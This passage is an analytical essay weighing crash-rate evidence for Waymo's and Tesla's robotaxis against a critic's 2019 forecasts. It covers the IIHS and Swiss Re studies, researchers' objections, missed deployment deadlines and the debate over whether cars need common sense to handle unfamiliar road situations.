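Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They had 97 percent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

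Waymo bases its human figures on police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. That correction makes Waymo's record look better by comparison, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

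Waymo's staff produced these numbers, using methods from peer-reviewed papers that its employees wrote. The best outside check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the IIHS, the insurers' research body. They took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and read the remaining 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of these crashes to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

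That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The companies reported no fatal crashes in those years.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the researchers relied on Waymo for both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. But for Waymo's rate to match the human rate, they would have had to miss about 140 reportable crashes in addition to the 64 they found. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Collision Repair Mag puts the sample at about 555,000 miles. Waymo reports a much larger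 reduction in San Francisco, 90 percent for injury crashes. The benchmarks may explain part of the gap, since the IIHS compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area and Waymo compares them with drivers in the busier districts it serves.

The study is also relevant to Miller's complaint. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, so by then the cars were avoiding some crashes that other people would have caused. Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

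Insurance claims show the same pattern. A study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models. The second figure helps answer the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with older ones. However, Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, was still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity and cost of claims.

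### Objections to the comparison

In January 2026 Zipper interviewed several researchers who did not accept that Waymo had proved its case. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since largely provided one, though nobody outside Waymo has audited the mileage figures it uses.

Liu also objected that the taxis had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both Waymo and the IIHS leave freeways out of the human figures, which corrects for freeway driving but not for how much of the remaining driving is on slow streets. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IIHS study, says that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of about 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably both drives more on such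 streets and is especially good at avoiding crashes on faster ones. In any case, the results can't yet be extended to freeways or to snow.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger, when nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found that crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone than crashes involving human drivers, and that empty cars account for about 42 percent of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen as much as injury crashes have. The IIHS figure of 68 percent also includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Empty cars therefore make the injury figures look better, but they can't account for most of the difference in crash rates.

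Koopman and Liu doubted whether Waymo should add up miles driven by different versions of its software, since an update could make the cars worse overnight. Koopman would restart the count after each major update. Waymo answers that this would leave too few miles to measure anything, and that it reviews every release. A good record over many releases is evidence that the reviews work, but they don't catch everything. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses.

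Missy Cummings of George Mason University asked how much the cars depend on remote staff who help them in difficult situations. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice. Where the safety comes from makes no difference to a passenger or pedestrian, but it matters to the claim that the software drives safely alone.

Waymo's safety case is weakest on deaths. By the time of Zipper's article, its cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this death rate was worse than the average American driver's, which is about one death per 80 million miles. But at the human rate, that distance would produce 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more about 47 percent of the time. The comparison is also biased against Waymo,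 because when someone dies in a collision between two cars, the national rate spreads the death over the miles of both, while Raifman's method counts it against Waymo's miles alone.

Waymo has passed the 265 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With two deaths, the threshold rises to about 557 million miles. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around two billion miles, and Waymo's director of safety research agreed in January that it was too early to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

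Safer cars could still increase total crashes if they led people to travel more. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20 percent safer but increase driving by 30 percent, which would raise crashes by 4 percent. At the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, such crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving.

All of this evidence is about Waymo. The IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other operator, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo had published enough mileage data. Dixon's 2019 complaint that little data supported the industry's safety claims still applies to Waymo's competitors.

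## Missed deadlines and the argument from unfamiliar situations

Dixon judged the industry's deadlines better than its safety statistics. His Autopilot article for Mind Matters News cited a 2015 Guardian forecast that readers would be "permanent" backseat drivers from 2020. Nearly all of them were still driving in 2020, and in late 2026 Tesla still sells a system that owners must supervise.

Waymo had promised to open a commercial taxi service in 2018. It met that deadline, just before the year ended, by changing what it delivered to a service with a safety driver in every car. Dixon's taxi article quoted Wired's verdict that Waymo had updated its software, adjusted its branding and called the result a launch. Waymo began removing the safety drivers in 2020, according to *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, a sceptical blog post from late 2025.

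Elon Musk missed by much more. He predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020, but Tesla did not start carrying passengers until June 2025, when it had 10 to 12 cars in Austin, each with a safety monitor. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites crowd-sourced figures of just over 1,300 cars by December 2026. That is about 0.13 percent of the million he predicted, six years late. A million robotaxis has since become one of the targets in Musk's pay package.

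Dixon blamed the hype on "overconfidence in technology and underappreciation of humans". Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, has a more useful explanation, which the blog post quotes at length. After a faultless Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, he thought the product was close. He later came to see the work as a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 percent, then to 99.9 percent and so on, takes as much effort as the one before.

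A rough calculation shows why demonstrations mislead. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles has about a 98 percent chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without making such a mistake. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. If each of the car's mistakes hurt someone, it would have to become about 265 times more reliable to match those drivers, which is between two and three more nines of reliability.

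### Levandowski's change of mind

Dixon especially liked to cite Anthony Levandowski, the Waymo co-founder who had turned to driver assistance, as evidence against the deadlines. In his June 2019 article, Dixon asked whether it was too much to hope for "a full conversion". But Levandowski was by then running Pronto AI, so his business interests had changed along with his opinion, which makes his testimony less persuasive.

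The passage that Dixon quoted contrasted Pronto with Waymo, Aurora and Voyage, which were still pursuing full automation. Voyage later gave up, Aurora abandoned cars for lorries, and Waymo succeeded. Pronto went on to attempt self-driving lorries, then moved to autonomous trucks that haul rock at mines. This suggests that Levandowski had lost faith in using driverless vehicles on public roads more than in the vehicles themselves.

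The rest of the industry's record supports Dixon's doubts better, since most self-driving efforts under way in 2019 probably failed. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Lyft sold its own to Toyota, and Argo, Drive.ai and Ghost Locomotion all gave up or ran out of money. In December 2024, General Motors closed the robotaxi business of Cruise, a company once valued at $30 billion.

### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

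By September 2026 Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company does not publish the size of each fleet, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its territory in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

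Waymo's driverless rides are no longer demonstrations. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's utilities regulator showing that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. The miles the cars drive empty are a commercial weakness, though, because nobody pays for them.

Tesla is well behind. 刘 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* that Tesla began offering the public rides in Austin without a safety monitor in January 2026. By June only about 20 of its cars were running without one, although the service covered the whole metropolitan area. Texas had 42 registered robotaxis from Tesla and 577 from Waymo. Tesla's Austin cars had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor on board.

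Growth then sped up. Tesla announced in September that it had passed one million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that total included supervised driving. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

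Most of these cities are warm. Waymo reported in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow. Waymo's Denver service, which opened in September 2026, will now provide evidence from a winter with public passengers.

Driverless cars have been slow to reach southeast Michigan, which is consistent with Dixon's suggestion that the region would be hard for them. Waymo began testing cars without drivers in downtown Detroit only in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026), more than seven years after his article. Tesla was testing Cybercabs in the area by November, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026). WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) treats the region's snow and ice as an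 open test for both companies.

### Dixon's own forecasts

Dixon's own prediction should be held to the standard he applied to Musk. In May 2019 he wrote that the best experts, none of whom he named, believed that removing the driver was "at best, decades away". This was badly wrong for Level 4, where a car needs no driver within set limits, because Waymo began removing its safety drivers within 20 months. The words "at best" make the error worse because they mean that early success was impossible, not just unlikely.

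He might reply that the driver has only moved to an office. When a Waymo car can't tell which lane to take, for example, it stops and contacts a member of staff, who picks the lane or sometimes draws a path for it to follow. Waymo calls this "fleet response". Karpathy said that the companies had not removed people but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

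He is right that the cars don't work entirely alone, but that doesn't make the forecast correct. A helper who answers a question from a stationary car does a different job from a taxi driver, who must be in the car and steer it for every mile. How many drivers the system replaces depends on how many cars each helper can serve.

The June forecast that fully autonomous vehicles had "little to no chance" in the coming decades fails in the same way if it covers Waymo's taxis. If it means Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a person could, it has held for its first seven years. In June 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, declined to say when Level 5 would arrive. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said that year that he did not know whether, in his lifetime, robotaxis would do more of America's driving than people.

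Waymo's method of expansion also shows how far it is from Level 5, since a Level 5 car would not need streets to be mapped or tested with specialist drivers first. When Waymo announced plans for Germany in August 2026, it said it would take both steps before launching in a city, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Dixon's forecast has held for seven years, but that is weak support for a claim about decades, and he never gave an end date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a more useful approach. In 2018, he attached dates to his predictions about self-driving cars and promised to grade himself against them every January for 32 years (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). Readers can tell on a particular day whether Brooks was wrong, whereas "the coming decades" leaves Dixon's Level 5 forecast open until at least 2039.

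### The argument from unfamiliar situations

The argument underlying the forecasts would make their dates irrelevant if it were sound. Dixon never set it out in order, but it needs three premises: roads keep producing situations that no one has prepared for, learned systems rely on past examples, and handling something new safely requires understanding, which machines lack. The conclusion is that a machine will eventually get a case wrong, however many examples its makers collect.

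Dixon's most concrete example, rain, fits this argument poorly because everyone is familiar with rain. It troubled Waymo's cars in 2019, but the company had dealt with it by 2025, and no one claimed that the cars had been given a mind.

Local driving customs support Dixon's argument better. Drivers in one city may pull into a gap in traffic that drivers in another would consider too risky, and the written rules don't settle who is right. A car trained on examples from Phoenix may therefore misjudge traffic elsewhere. But a company can collect new examples in each place, as Waymo set out to do in Germany. Local customs make expansion slow and expensive, which is a much stronger reason to doubt Level 5 than to doubt a taxi service in one city.

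Dixon's poker example describes the wrong program. His remark about searching "to the end of the game", reported in Mind Matters News' *Can the AI Poker Champ Improve Real-World Decisions?* (2019), fits Libratus, an older program for two players. The article was about its successor, Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker. Facebook AI explained that Pluribus did this by searching only a few moves ahead. Fortune (2019) reported that it looked two or three rounds ahead because searching to the end was too difficult with six players.

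Pluribus is therefore closer to a counterexample. It played well without foreseeing how the game would end, and drivers do the same when they look a few seconds ahead and keep revising their plans. The same point counts against another of Dixon's articles, which Mind Matters News introduces with the claim that traffic, like the weather, is inherently unpredictable. If it is, people can drive in it without being able to predict it.

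A better objection would have been that poker has a fixed deck and a short list of legal moves, while nobody can list everything that might turn up on a road. Eric Holloway, a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, came closer to this in the same article when he argued that modern AI cannot generalize beyond its data.

### Common sense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave the argument its strongest form in The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). She points out that a person will drive over a paper bag in the road, swerve around broken glass, stop for a dog and keep driving towards pigeons, which will fly away. Someone who sees a ball bounce into the street knows that a child may follow.

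Mitchell attributes these judgments to "core knowledge" about objects, causes and other people's intentions. Babies have some of it within months, and adults are mostly unaware of using it, so she doubts that engineers can write it down as rules or that more training data will supply it. A car without it will make mistakes a human driver wouldn't, such as braking hard for something harmless and surprising the driver behind.

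Her position is more careful than Dixon's. She says a lack of common sense is probably the main obstacle to wide deployment, but she thinks machines might acquire it if they learned as children do, through exploration and contact with people. Dixon ended his 2020 article by saying that only humans have minds. Because she is describing a fault in current designs, evidence for her view does not necessarily support his.

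Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied that the car doesn't need this knowledge. He wrote that the driver who confidently ploughs through a pile of leaves is the one who hits the tree trunk hidden underneath, and that a car would learn a different "common sense", focused on road safety.

Downes is right that much of what a person knows about leaves and pigeons is irrelevant to driving, and that some of it encourages bad risks. But his reply is a prediction about what cars will learn, and he offers no evidence for it. Excessive caution is also a problem, because a car that treats every pile of leaves as a tree trunk will keep blocking the street.

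Mitchell expected self-driving cars to be hit from behind because they brake needlessly, but the IIHS later found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars less often than they ran into human-driven ones.

### How the cars deal with rare cases

Engineers have put much of their work into making unfamiliar situations familiar, without first settling whether a car understands anything. Vanhoucke said that Waymo's fleet encounters situations every week or month that a person might encounter once in a lifetime. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, so the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by mid-2026 amount to roughly 350 driving lifetimes. Waymo can use what one car encounters to improve the software in all its cars.

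Companies can also simulate variations of those examples, making any recorded encounter darker, faster or more crowded. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. But somebody has to think of the right variation or build a program that will generate it. Uber's engineers, for example, had not made proper allowance for jaywalkers.

The cars also do not have to rely on examples alone. Drago Anguelov, who led research at Waymo, said in 2021 that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was "still an open research problem". Waymo therefore combined machine learning with expert knowledge.

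Tesla is taking the opposite approach, according to *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026). It relies mainly on end-to-end learning, in which one system learns to turn camera images directly into driving, and hopes this will let it enter new cities faster than Waymo. Wayve, which has a similar strategy, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. That is good evidence that such a system can cope with new streets, but a short visit to a city is a poor test of how it handles rare events.

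The late-2025 blog post declared that Tesla's approach had failed. That was premature, because Tesla began public rides without safety monitors a few weeks later. The safety of these rides is still unproven, though, because the fleet is small and the mileage figures are unclear.

With cautious stopping and remote advice, the car only has to detect that it is unsure, stop somewhere safe and ask a person, who supplies whatever understanding the situation requires. Dixon's conclusion would not follow even if his third premise were entirely true, because a taxi service can rely on human understanding without putting a person in each car.

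This is close to the human-machine partnership that Dixon recommended. It also avoids Autopilot's worst feature, since the remote helper can wait for a question instead of watching for hours. But the method works only when the car has time to stop, is connected to the helper, and can detect that it can't handle the situation.

### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

The school bus failures behind Waymo's recall do not fit the argument from unfamiliar situations well. Stopped school buses appear on American streets every school day, and the law specifies how drivers must respond to them. The failures are embarrassing for Waymo and a good reason for the tests Dixon wanted, but engineers can correct them without solving the problem of common sense. They also show a limit of remote advice, since software that wrongly classifies passing a bus as safe would not trigger a request for help.

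Floodwater is better evidence for Mitchell's argument. A flooded road can look like a wet one, and a driver has to infer the depth from a half-covered kerb or a stranded car. Some robotaxis drove into floodwater. People do too, sometimes fatally, so understanding water does not guarantee good judgment about it. Still, a person who stops at the edge is using the kind of physical knowledge Mitchell describes.

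The robotaxis that drove through a police operation also lacked a sense of what other people are doing and why, which she emphasizes as well. Most drivers who come upon armed officers will realize that the ordinary rules no longer apply, even if they have never seen such a thing before. This failure fits Dixon's claim that driving takes judgment more closely than any of the other documented failures. A company can add such a scene to its training and simulations once it has happened, although the next emergency will look different.

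The Waymos that froze during the San Francisco power cut had the opposite problem. A stationary car is an obstacle in a city whose traffic lights have failed. Stopping is a good response when one car can't handle a situation on a quiet street, but it is much worse when the same event affects many cars at once, because they block the roads together and may all need help from the same staff.

Despite these failures, self-driving cars give tens of thousands of rides a day in California and have an injury crash rate far below that of human drivers. Those rides must include many situations that nobody planned for in detail. This record shows that a car can be safer than people on average even if it occasionally does something that hardly any person would do, though it doesn't show that the cars understand what they are doing. Dixon's third premise is false if "safely" means causing fewer injuries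 than human drivers do. It may be true if the word means never making a mistake that a human wouldn't make, but human drivers don't have to meet an equivalent standard.

Dixon's argument has more force against Level 5. Waymo chooses its streets, maps them in advance, and can keep its cars out of conditions they aren't ready for. On an unmapped mountain road in a snowstorm, with no phone signal, a car would have no local examples to draw on and no way to get human help, and stopping might strand its passengers in the cold.
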